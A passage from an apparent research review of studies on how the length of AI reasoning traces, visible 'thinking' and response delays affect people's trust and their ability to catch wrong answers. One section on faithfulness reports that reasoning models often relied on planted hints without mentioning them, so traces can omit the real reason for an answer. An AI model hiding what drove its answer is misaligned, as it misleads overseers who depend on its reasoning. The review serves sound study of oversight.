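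Longer reasoning also took longer to appear. The text was displayed word by word, at 20 words per second, and participants could not make their final decision until it finished. In the printed example, the brief text takes about three seconds and the extensive one about nine. The spinner lasted as long as the brief text would have, so those two groups can be compared fairly, but the extensive group both read more and waited longer. If they judged the AI less favorably because of the wait, as Efendić and colleagues' participants did with slow algorithms, the wait could have hidden some benefit of the longer text.

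### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Steyvers and colleagues' readers trusted an answer more when it came with a short reason than when it came with none, and so did Chen and colleagues' hiring managers. The studies' results differ only when the text gets about three times as long.

#### Range of lengths

People may respond to added text only up to a point. Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, had people choose a route with the help of an AI whose explanations were 50, 100, 300 or 1,000 Japanese characters long. People accepted the AI's advice more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ among 100, 300 and 1,000. The researchers put the threshold at about 100 characters, or 50 English words.

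A threshold would reconcile the two main studies. Steyvers and colleagues' short explanations, at 24 to 34 words, were below it and their long ones were above it. Both texts in Chen and colleagues' example are above it. But the people in Maehigashi and Yamada's study were choosing a route, which has no right answer, and finding no difference among three lengths doesn't prove that they had the same effect. Maehigashi and Yamada also found that length did not change how much people said they trusted the AI. Their threshold therefore describes people's actions rather than the beliefs that Steyvers and colleagues measured.

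#### Whether people saw more than one length

Each participant in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments read about four or five answers in each style, so the differences in length were easy to notice. Each of Chen and colleagues' participants saw only one amount of reasoning, and a text of 180 words may not seem long to someone who has nothing to compare it with.

But length can matter without such a comparison, as Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) found in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. Their 458 participants had reviewed papers or supervised reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each participant rated the quality of one review of a paper in their field, in either its original form or a padded version. The researchers padded reviews by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions.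 This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 and added nothing useful.

The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher than the unpadded versions on a 7-point scale. Between two ratings of the same review, one for each version, the padded version had the higher rating about 64 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. Ratings by the reviewers' supervisors also rose, but by less (0.39 points). Ratings of whether the review covered everything it should rose the most, by 0.83 points on a 5-point scale.

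This makes it unlikely that the design alone explains the disagreement. It also counts against a general threshold of 50 words, since even the unpadded reviews were far longer. But these experts had read many reviews, so they could compare each one with the usual length. Chen and colleagues' participants did not know how much an AI normally writes about a job candidate. Regular chatbot users see long and short replies every day, so they are more like the reviewers and Steyvers and colleagues' participants.

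#### Explanations and traces

The reasoning that Chen and colleagues tested was more like the explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested than the names suggest. Gemini's raw trace was too long for the task, so Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite it. For the extensive text, they asked for "alternative reasons that support the final decision", written as though the writer were still working it out. For the brief text, they asked for a single clear line of reasoning and ruled out any verdict such as "difficult to decide".

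The rewritten reasoning reads like thinking aloud, but it is closer to an explanation than to a trace. Chen and colleagues point out that real reasoning contains inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, and their rewriting removed most of these. A reader of the original might have seen Gemini favor the candidate, change course and change back, and might have trusted it less as a result. Neither study showed people a real trace, so the difference between traces and explanations is probably not why the studies' results differ.

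#### Confidence and decisions

A reader can become more confident without acting differently. If a longer text raises someone's confidence from 0.80 to 0.85, Steyvers and colleagues' measure detects the change, but Chen and colleagues' may not, because that person would probably have accepted the answer either way.

Agreement in the hiring task was also high to begin with. The measure counts every final decision that matched the AI's recommendation, including those participants had already reached alone. In the first phase, agreement was 90 percent with the brief text, so a longer text had little room to raise it. This explanation is less convincing for the second phase, when people with the brief text disagreed with the AI on almost 19 percent of candidates. But many of them had a good reason to disagree and may have been hard to persuade.

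The 0.4-point gap also doesn't rule out a small effect. Each group made about 5,000 decisions in the second phase. Even if all the decisions were independent, chance could shift the gap by about 1.5 points in either direction, so the longer text may have raised agreement by nearly 2 points.

Anyone could check this explanation with the public data from Steyvers and colleagues. They recorded which answers people picked and how confident people were, but they report agreement only for all nine styles together. If agreement did not rise with length, even though confidence did, the two studies would not conflict.

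#### Something to check the answer against

The hiring managers had decided before they saw the AI's text, and they had past cases to judge it by. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had not answered beforehand, and most knew nothing about the subject. This may have made them more easily influenced by length, like Wood and colleagues' least informed students. This explanation has limits, because length also influenced Goldberg and colleagues' reviewers, who were experts and had the paper in front of them.

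Of these explanations, the difference between measuring confidence and measuring decisions seems the most likely to matter, because it could make the studies disagree even if people responded to length the same way in both. The range of lengths seems the next most likely. An experiment could test both explanations by showing people texts of 10, 30, 60, 180 and 500 words and asking for a probability and a decision after each one.

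### Professionals reading AI output

Two studies from 2026 tested professionals on AI-written text of different lengths, and in both of them something else changed along with the length.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from scans and a short description. Some worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The standard output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation and averaged 63 words. The differential diagnosis listed five possibilities in ranked order, each with a short justification, and averaged 209 words. The chain of thought gave step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis and averaged 189 words.

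Of the two long formats, only the list led radiologists to accept wrong diagnoses more often than the standard output did. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their own between 63 and 80 percent of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With the step-by-step text, they followed a wrong diagnosis 30 percent of the time, about the same as with the standard output (25 to 31 percent), although the step-by-step text was three times as long. If length by itself made these experts accept wrong answers, the step-by-step text should have done so too.

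These percentages are based on few cases. GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong for four of the 20 patients in the step-by-step format and five in the standard format, and the diagnosis at the top of its list was wrong for seven. These were not always the same patients. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the patients for whom all the formats were right or all were wrong, the step-by-step text no longer had a significant advantage. After they adjusted for output length, radiologists with the step-by-step text still did better than those without AI. But outputs in the same format were similar in length, so no adjustment can cleanly separate the effect of length from that of format.

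*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a medium length is best. The researchers recruited 24 people from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare to judge 15 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 to questions from a critical-thinking test. Seven of the answers were wrong. The researchers sorted the answers, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into short, medium and long. According to their statistical model, people rejected 25 percent of short wrong answers, 54 percent of medium ones and 31 percent of long ones. Length made little difference for correct answers.

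The peak in the middle is weak evidence for an ideal length. The three groups contain different questions, because Friedman and colleagues did not write short, medium and long versions of each answer. Seven answers were wrong across the three groups, so one easily spotted mistake could account for much of the peak. The 95 percent ranges are wide, at 36 to 71 percent for medium answers and 17 to 49 percent for long ones. The researchers also created the errors by changing only GPT-5's conclusion and leaving its reasoning intact, so that a careful reader could notice the contradiction. But when a model makes a mistake by itself, its reasoning often leads smoothly to the wrong conclusion.

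The cleanest evidence that length affects professional reviewers' judgments comes from Goldberg and colleagues, who varied length and changed little else. However, people wrote the text in that study, and the experts rated its quality rather than deciding whether an answer was correct.

### The missing experiment on trace length

Apparently nobody has published an experiment, with ordinary users or experts, that changes only the length of a real reasoning trace and measures whether people believe the answer. Studies of visible reasoning tend to vary its form. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats of GPT-5's reasoning, and they acknowledge that the formats also differed in length, wording and detail. Palod and colleagues showed some people full traces and others summaries, which differ in many ways besides length.

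The existing results may not hold for much longer reasoning. The longest AI-written text in any of the experiments on length, from Maehigashi and Yamada, was about 500 English words, which people can read in a couple of minutes. A trace of 20,000 tokens is about 30 times as long, and readers who only skim it may take its length as a sign that the model was careful or that it was struggling.

Researchers already have the material for a direct test. Feng and colleagues, for example, collected 16 traces from each model for every question, of different lengths and with both right and wrong answers. Researchers could show readers some of these traces and ask whether they accept each answer, then use the same texts to measure both how well length predicts correctness and how much readers rely on it. Long traces in that collection were more often wrong, so readers who trusted them more would be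 mistaking a sign of error for a sign of reliability. None of the experiments above could have detected this mistake, because they either made length unrelated to correctness or did not measure the relationship.

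## Experiments on whether visible reasoning helps people catch errors

Several experiments have tested whether visible reasoning helps people find mistakes, so that they accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Most tested people who could not solve the problem themselves. If visible reasoning did help in this way, people would have good reason to trust an answer with a long trace.

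### Full traces on hard exam problems

The most direct test used the traces, summaries and explanations that Palod and colleagues had prepared for the same exam problems. Their participants were high school graduates, in five groups of 25, who could follow an argument but could seldom solve the problems themselves. The participants judged R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

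One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation that argued for the answer, or an explanation that argued both for and against it. Palod and colleagues report how many answers people accepted, and what share of the accepted answers were wrong, which they call false trust:

| What people saw | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
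| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% |

They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Their results for right and wrong answers separately do not support this conclusion about traces:

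| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

With the full trace, people accepted right answers almost 15 points more often and wrong answers about as often as before. If the trace had only persuaded them, both figures should have risen. Because half the answers were right, the last column is also the AUC of these yes-or-no judgments, which rose from 0.53 to about 0.6. The trace was therefore somewhat informative, but it helped people recognize right answers rather than catch errors, and they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The one-sided explanation is better described as persuasive,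 because it also raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points.

Palod and colleagues also say that only the arguments for and against led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. By their own figures, the summary also did both, but to a lesser extent.

These differences are all uncertain, because each percentage of right or wrong answers accepted comes from about 100 judgments. Even if the judgments were independent, the full trace could have changed acceptance of wrong answers by anything from a 14-point drop to a 14-point rise. Its effect on right answers could be between 2 and 28 points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made several judgments. Palod and colleagues compared the other four conditions with the one that gave arguments for and against. Only two of their 12 comparisons of people's judgments were statistically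 significant, and neither involved traces.

Participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages imply these counts for the group that saw full traces:

| The reader said the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Did not help | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When people found the trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. Of the 46 wrong answers they rejected, 38 came with a trace they rated unhelpful. People may have spotted errors mainly when the trace made no sense to them, and they usually accepted a wrong answer if its trace was readable. However, they judged the answer before they rated the trace, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer.

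### Arguments for and against

People who saw arguments for and against an answer made about as many correct judgments as those who saw the full trace. But they were more cautious, accepting both right and wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often. Whether that caution helps depends on how often the AI is right.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. Sixteen participants saw an explanation in which ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, argued for its own verdict. Another 16 saw one argument that the claim was true and one that it was false. When ChatGPT's verdict was right, people judged 87 percent of claims correctly with the one-sided explanation and 73 percent with both arguments. When its verdict was wrong, the figures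 were 35 percent and 56 percent, respectively.

Hearing both sides thus cost 14 points when the AI was right and gained 21 when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only when

$$21\,(1-p) > 14\,p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < 0.60$$

ChatGPT was right on 78 percent of the claims, so showing both sides would have lowered overall accuracy. The same calculation for Palod and colleagues' one-sided and two-sided explanations gives a threshold of 64 percent AI accuracy. Their AI was right half the time, which is below both thresholds, so the calculation favors the two-sided format.

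Both thresholds are rough, and they hold only if people would treat a more reliable AI the same way. But if a model is right nine times out of ten, then by these figures showing both sides is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least five or six times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which may be true of a drug dose but not of a restaurant tip.

Longer explanations do not always increase trust. Palod and colleagues allowed up to 250 words for each side, so two-sided explanations could be twice as long as one-sided ones, yet people accepted fewer answers when shown the two-sided ones.

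### Explanations that contradict themselves

If people catch errors by noticing that an explanation doesn't make sense, contradictions in it should help them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual yes-or-no questions with help from an AI. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. They varied whether the AI's answer was correct, whether it had an explanation and whether it had links to sources.

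When there were no links, an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2 to 78.2 percent and with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 percent. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because these questions tended to mislead people. Agreement rose more for correct answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report the difference as significant. People also became more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, so an explanation may discourage them from checking further.

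Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3 percent when it was consistent, and about 73 percent when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation.

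The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study occurred naturally, in the explanations for three questions that may have differed from the rest in other ways. Si and colleagues found similar evidence when participants gave their reasons in their own words. Those who rejected a wrong verdict from ChatGPT most often said that its explanation contradicted itself (about 41 percent of cases).

Links to sources helped more consistently. When answers had no explanations, links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by about 6, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. A few links take up almost no space, but they let people check the answer against something the AI did not write.

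Some wrong answers come with explanations that contain no error for a reader to catch. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income exceeded a threshold. Participants saw a short list of facts and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in most conditions with a neutral or persuasive written explanation. Explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, even though they learned after each decision whether they had been right. An exploratory analysis suggested that the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

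A student who studies hard and rarely misses class may still fail, so a prediction that the student will pass can be wrong even when the explanation for it is sensible. Reading that explanation carefully won't reveal the error. On Palod and colleagues' exam problems, by contrast, a wrong answer usually requires a wrong step, which could explain why visible reasoning was more informative there.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

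Planting errors gives researchers control over what there is to find. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, started with reasoning that an AI had written about moral situations, each shown in a picture with a short text. They checked that the reasoning was sound and then made flawed versions, which left out a necessary step, contradicted an earlier statement or invented a detail. Each of 800 participants read one piece of reasoning and its verdict, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system:

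| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details, and trusted the system less when the reasoning contained them. Missing steps were much harder to notice, probably because readers have no sentence to object to. Some readers may have noticed a gap but thought the missing step too obvious to count as an error. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models.

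Park and colleagues emphasize that people often trust flawed reasoning when they agree with its verdict. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who missed the error rated their trust at 3.12 on average, close to the rating for sound reasoning, while those who noticed it rated their trust at 1.99. Errors may lower trust only when people notice them. But the researchers could not assign people to notice an error, so it may also be that people who already agreed with the verdict looked less carefully.

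The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. People reported an error 50.4 percent of the time when the reasoning used hedges such as "might", 47.0 percent when it was neutral and 40.5 percent when it used phrases such as "without doubt". Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust. A confident tone may therefore discourage checking without making people more trusting, but part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, because the three figures seem to include responses to sound reasoning. They average 46 percent, which is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning in the table (about 48) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (about 58).

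The experiment asked participants directly whether there was an error, so ordinary readers might find fewer. The moral questions also lack the firm answers of exam questions, so the study is a better measure of whether people notice flawed reasoning than of whether they reject wrong answers.

An overseer could ask another AI to look for errors instead. The six models that Park and colleagues tested also had more trouble detecting missing steps than contradictions. When the researchers told a model specifically to look for missing steps, it found 90 percent of them but reported errors in half of the texts that had no errors.

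### How length could get in the way

None of these experiments changed only the length of the reasoning, and most used texts short enough to read in full. A long trace could make errors harder to catch in at least three ways.

#### The cost of reading

A 15,000-word trace takes about an hour to read at 250 words a minute, and traces are harder to read than ordinary prose. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed people R1's raw traces, summaries of under 100 words, or explanations, with 25 people for each type of text. On a 5-point scale for how well they understood the reasoning, people rated the raw traces 3.46 and the summaries 4.55. They rated the mental demand at 4.65 for the traces and 2.87 for the summaries, and their frustration at 4.58 and 2.04.

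These ratings show that raw traces take more effort to read. They don't show that the effort makes people miss errors, because participants only rated the text. The summaries also differed from the traces in more than length, since summarizing removes the repetition and changes of direction that make a trace confusing. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants also rated traces less helpful than explanations, yet they made slightly more correct judgments with the traces.

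#### Errors among correct steps

In a long trace, a reader has to get through more correct steps before reaching the wrong one. Kim and colleagues suggest that contradictions may have little effect if a response is so long and complex that people don't notice them, but did not test this.

Even a reader who checks every step could run into trouble, because some correct steps will look wrong. Suppose a trace has *n* steps, and a wrong answer comes from exactly one bad step. The reader notices a bad step with probability *d*, mistakes a good step for a bad one with probability *f*, and rejects the answer if any step looks bad. If the steps are independent, the reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is

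$$\mathrm{AUC}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,1+(d-f)(1-f)^{\,n-1}\bigr]$$

With *d* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.01, the AUC is 0.79 for a trace of 20 steps and 0.50, or chance, for one of 500. A reader of the long trace almost always finds something that looks wrong, whether or not the answer is right. A sensible reader would start to ignore small doubts, which would reduce false alarms but let more real errors through. This is only a calculation, and apparently nobody has tested it by planting the same error in a short trace and a long one.

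A reader who looks for the sentence where a model's reasoning went wrong may not find one. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after each step and let it continue 50 times from there. The share of continuations that ended in the original answer shows how far the model had settled on it. When a small reasoning model got a mathematics problem wrong, it moved towards its wrong answer gradually in 59 percent of cases and through one sudden step in 24 percent.

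#### Self-corrections

Reasoning traces often contain phrases such as "let me check again", which readers may take as signs of care. Some of these checks are useful. In one geometry problem, Du and colleagues found a step that uncovered a sign error and raised the model's chance of reaching its correct final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. An earlier step with almost the same wording made no difference. The AI judges they tested often could not tell from the text which steps had mattered, and people might do no better.

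Other checks are trivial. Palod and colleagues reproduce a correct solution in which R1 writes "But wait" near the end, followed only by a remark that the answer options are labelled with letters. Many such remarks make a trace look thorough, but they lengthen it without making the answer more reliable.

Palod and colleagues suspect that familiar problem-solving language persuades people that the answer must be right. None of the experiments in this section tested this by adding or removing self-corrections. Readers who take self-corrections as a good sign would sometimes be right, because Du and colleagues found that steps in which the model deals with its own uncertainty were often among those that mattered in correct solutions. But Feng and colleagues found that traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were more often wrong, so readers who trust an answer more every time the model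 changes direction would sometimes be misled.

### Whether the trace shows what produced the answer

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. One test is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favors option B, and see whether the model changes its answer to B without mentioning the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned relying on such hints less than 20 percent of the time. When a model relies on a hint without mentioning it, the trace can be long and detailed and still leave out the main reason for the answer.

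Other tests of faithfulness are harder to interpret. In some, researchers corrupt a step in a finished trace and see whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, they may conclude that the step had no real effect on the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) points out that a model reading a finished trace tends to repeat whatever answer the trace states, so the step could still have mattered when the model first worked the problem out.

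Readers are also poor at seeing how the parts of a trace depend on each other. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from traces for simple arithmetic problems and recorded whether the model's later text changed. They showed 80 people a sentence from a trace and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. People were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and those who took longer did no better. In one problem, the sentence that had influenced the later text was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, which most readers would take for filler.

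A reader can catch an error in a reasoning trace without knowing which earlier sentence led the model to write it. For example, a reader can object if the trace says that 16 divided by 4 is 5. Even an unfaithful trace can be useful in this way. If a model takes a wrong answer from a hint and then writes a mathematical argument for it, the argument must contain a flaw, which a capable reader could find. But on questions without conclusive arguments, such as which job candidate to hire, the model can give plausible reasons for either choice, so a reader who doesn't know about the hint may have nothing to object to.

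### Professional reviewers

Doctors, programmers and other professionals might get more from a reasoning trace than the people in these experiments, because they can check its steps. But in the best evidence so far, from Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help radiologists reject GPT-4's wrong diagnoses.

Palod and colleagues' results offer a hint about how knowledge matters. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem:

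| The participant said | Correct judgments, answer only | Correct judgments, summary | Correct judgments, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know the answer | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.6% |
| I might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 51.8% | 61.7% |
| I cannot solve it | 46.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% |

People who thought they knew the answer did worse with the full trace than with no reasoning, while everyone else did better with it. An expert who can compare the AI's answer with their own may gain little from the trace and could abandon a correct judgment after reading it. But few participants said they knew the answer, so the drop in that group could easily be due to chance. The participants were also high school graduates judging their own ability, not professionals.

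Levy and colleagues asked people to guess how a model uses its text, and technical training did not help. People with a background in science or engineering scored 28 percent, and others scored 30 percent. Reviewing code is a different task because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Where such a test exists, it will often catch errors that reading would miss, however long the trace is.

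## Experiments on how long people wait for an answer

People who never open a reasoning trace still notice how long an answer takes. In most older experiments on algorithms, people judged slower predictions to be less accurate. Results from experiments with chatbots are more mixed. A wait of several seconds can make a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful, but no experiment has clearly shown that the wait makes people more likely to believe a modern chatbot.

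### Waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 Americans work with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person had a fixed delay of about 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every reply. During the wait, the screen showed a pulsing cursor, with no label suggesting that the model was thinking. The text then appeared at 25 tokens per second in all three groups.

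About half the participants did creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan or writing the missing middle of an article. The others did advice tasks, such as weighing a promotion against a job offer. Everyone completed three tasks, asked the chatbot as many questions as they liked, and rated it once at the end on seven 7-point scales.

| Wait before the first word | Noticed a delay | Thoughtfulness (1–7) |
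|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 26.6% | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 66.3% | 6.09 |
| 20 seconds | 81.5% | 6.11 |

The 2-second group rated the answers significantly less thoughtful than the 9-second and 20-second groups did. Usefulness ratings were highest at 9 seconds (6.44, against 6.19 at 2 seconds), but the 20-second group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either other group, so the peak is tentative. Delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust.

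These effects are small. The rise of 0.33 points in thoughtfulness is about a third of a standard deviation, and delay accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in that rating. Testing seven ratings also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. With a strict correction for this, the result for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) is right at the threshold for significance, and the one for usefulness (p = 0.028) is not significant.

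The lack of an effect on trust is not strong evidence either. If trust ratings varied as much as thoughtfulness ratings did, an equally large rise in trust would have had only about an even chance of reaching statistical significance with 80 people per group.

Delay did not significantly change how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text. But these participants were paid to finish three tasks, so they had a reason to carry on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Worth the Wait?* that in everyday use, slower replies make people less likely to continue the conversation.

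### How participants explained the delay

Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. The most common answer, from 63 people (45 percent), was that it made little or no difference. Another 43 (31 percent) took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14 percent suspected a technical fault. One person in the 20-second group wondered whether their internet connection had dropped.

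The 43 people who mentioned thinking probably don't account for the whole rise in thoughtfulness ratings. They made up at most about a quarter of the two slower groups. All of them would have had to give the maximum rating of 7 to produce the difference if the delay had affected nobody else. Either the delay also influenced people who didn't mention it, or part of the difference is due to chance.

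People showed little sign of using the delay to think for themselves. Only five of the 140, all in the 9-second groups, said they had spent the time on something useful, such as planning the next question or rereading the instructions. People might use a pause differently if they had an answer to check.

### Whether the answers were the same

All participants used the same model, GPT-4o, but they wrote their own prompts and it generated a new reply to each, so the output was not identical across conditions. Intelligence was not one of the seven ratings. WSN (2026), New York University's student newspaper, got both points wrong when it reported that participants found slower responses more useful and intelligent "despite identical output across conditions".

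Tan and colleagues assigned the delays at random, so the replies should have been about equally good on average unless the delay itself changed them. It may have done so for a few people. Twelve participants said they had changed how they used the chatbot, seven of them in the 20-second groups. One had put as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid another wait. A fuller prompt often gets a better answer, so some of the higher ratings may have been deserved.

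The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20 percent longer than intended. That rule allows an extra 4 seconds in the 20-second group but only 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group, where a slightly slow connection could exclude someone.

The waits for a complete answer also differed proportionally less than the waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds for the first word. At 25 tokens per second, a 500-token reply takes another 20 seconds to appear, so the complete answer arrives after 22, 29 or 40 seconds. The longest of these waits is less than twice the shortest, compared with ten times for the first word.

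A more basic limit is that the tasks had no right answers; a slogan, for example, can only be good or bad. The experiment suggests that people take delay as a sign of thoughtfulness, but it can't show whether delay leads them to accept errors.

### Answers that can be checked

Lavnikevich's (2026) master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, came closer to testing this. Lavnikevich wrote simple and complex questions and their answers in advance, and made half the answers wrong. Participants received each answer after either 0.4 or 6 seconds, then said whether they believed it and how confident they were. In the first study, 36 people used a text chat that showed a typing indicator during the delay. In the second, 34 people heard the answers from a synthetic voice.

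Lavnikevich predicted that people would believe fast answers more often when the question was simple and slow answers more often when it was complex, much as Efendić and colleagues' account of slow algorithms would suggest. The averages in the text study followed this pattern, but the effect was not statistically significant. In the voice study, people tended to believe fast answers more often, and the predicted effect was again not significant. Both studies had so few participants that they could have missed a modest effect. Other analyses suggested that delay mattered more when people found it hard to judge whether an answer was right, but Lavnikevich had not planned these analyses.

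The clearest result, which is unrelated to delay, is that participants believed too many answers. They knew that half the answers were wrong, yet they believed 64.7 percent of all answers in the text study and 68.2 percent in the voice study. Even if they believed every correct answer, they must have believed at least 29 percent of the wrong ones in text and 36 percent in voice.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, also used factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Their 68 participants saw the chatbot's reasoning at once, after a short delay that depended on its length, or only when they clicked a button. People accepted 89 percent of answers when the reasoning appeared at once and 95 percent when it was delayed. With roughly 23 people per group, that difference was not significant. The planted errors were in the reasoning, not the answers,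 so the experiment couldn't show whether delay makes people accept wrong answers.

### Five seconds of visible thinking

Commercial chatbots often fill the wait with text about what the model is doing. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) studied such text with 234 people, who each asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. For two of the three groups, a panel showed one or two sentences of "thinking" for five seconds before the chatbot's suggestion appeared. This text stressed empathy for one group and expertise for the other. The third group saw no panel.

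Cox and colleagues had GPT-4o write the text as a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions, such as an aim to rely on evidence-based strategies. It was not a reasoning trace. They used the same instructions to generate the suggestions for all three groups.

The group that saw the expertise text averaged 71.6 on a 100-point scale of understanding and trust, significantly higher than the 61.7 averaged by the group with no panel. Only one of the scale's four items was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the chatbot's competence.

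Many participants described the five-second pause as effort. One who saw the empathy text said the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully". Another, who saw the expertise text, said "it was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". One person in the group with no panel complained that the AI had "put minimal effort into its response". But the researchers had asked those who saw the panel how they felt while the chatbot was "thinking", which may have encouraged them to describe the pause as effort.

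The display also had drawbacks. One participant was "irritated because it took too long". Another had expected a strategic, personal answer and was disappointed by a basic one, because "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Users of Buell and Norton's mock dating site reacted similarly to a poor match.

This design can't isolate the effect of duration. The groups with a panel had text to read, an animation to watch and a longer wait, while the control group had none of these, so any of the three could have raised the ratings. Cox and colleagues would have needed a control group that waited just as long, like the one that watched a spinner in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment. They would also have needed displays of different lengths, but all of theirs lasted five seconds. They acknowledge this and suggest that later studies vary the timing.

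### Delay in spoken conversation

Delay had clearer drawbacks in Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues' *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025). Fifty-four people wearing virtual reality headsets talked to nine characters, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. A language model generated the characters' replies, which began 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds after the person stopped speaking. During the wait, the character did nothing, showed a loading icon with a sound, or touched its head and said something like "Hmm, let's see".

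After each conversation, participants rated their agreement with the statement that the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive". Agreement fell as the delay grew. When the character did nothing to fill the wait, the difference in agreement between delays of 1.5 and 6.5 seconds was significant. Participants also felt less engaged and less willing to talk to the slow characters again. When they named the character they liked least, 61 percent picked one with the longest delay, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

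The spoken fillers made replies seem faster with delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds, but in direct comparisons they did not significantly improve ratings of competence. The loading icon did not significantly improve any rating.

People may have rated that statement lower without doubting what the characters told them. The statement combines three qualities, and a slow character is less interactive even if its information is correct. The participants were playing through scenes, such as returning a shirt, and did not have to decide whether an answer was true.

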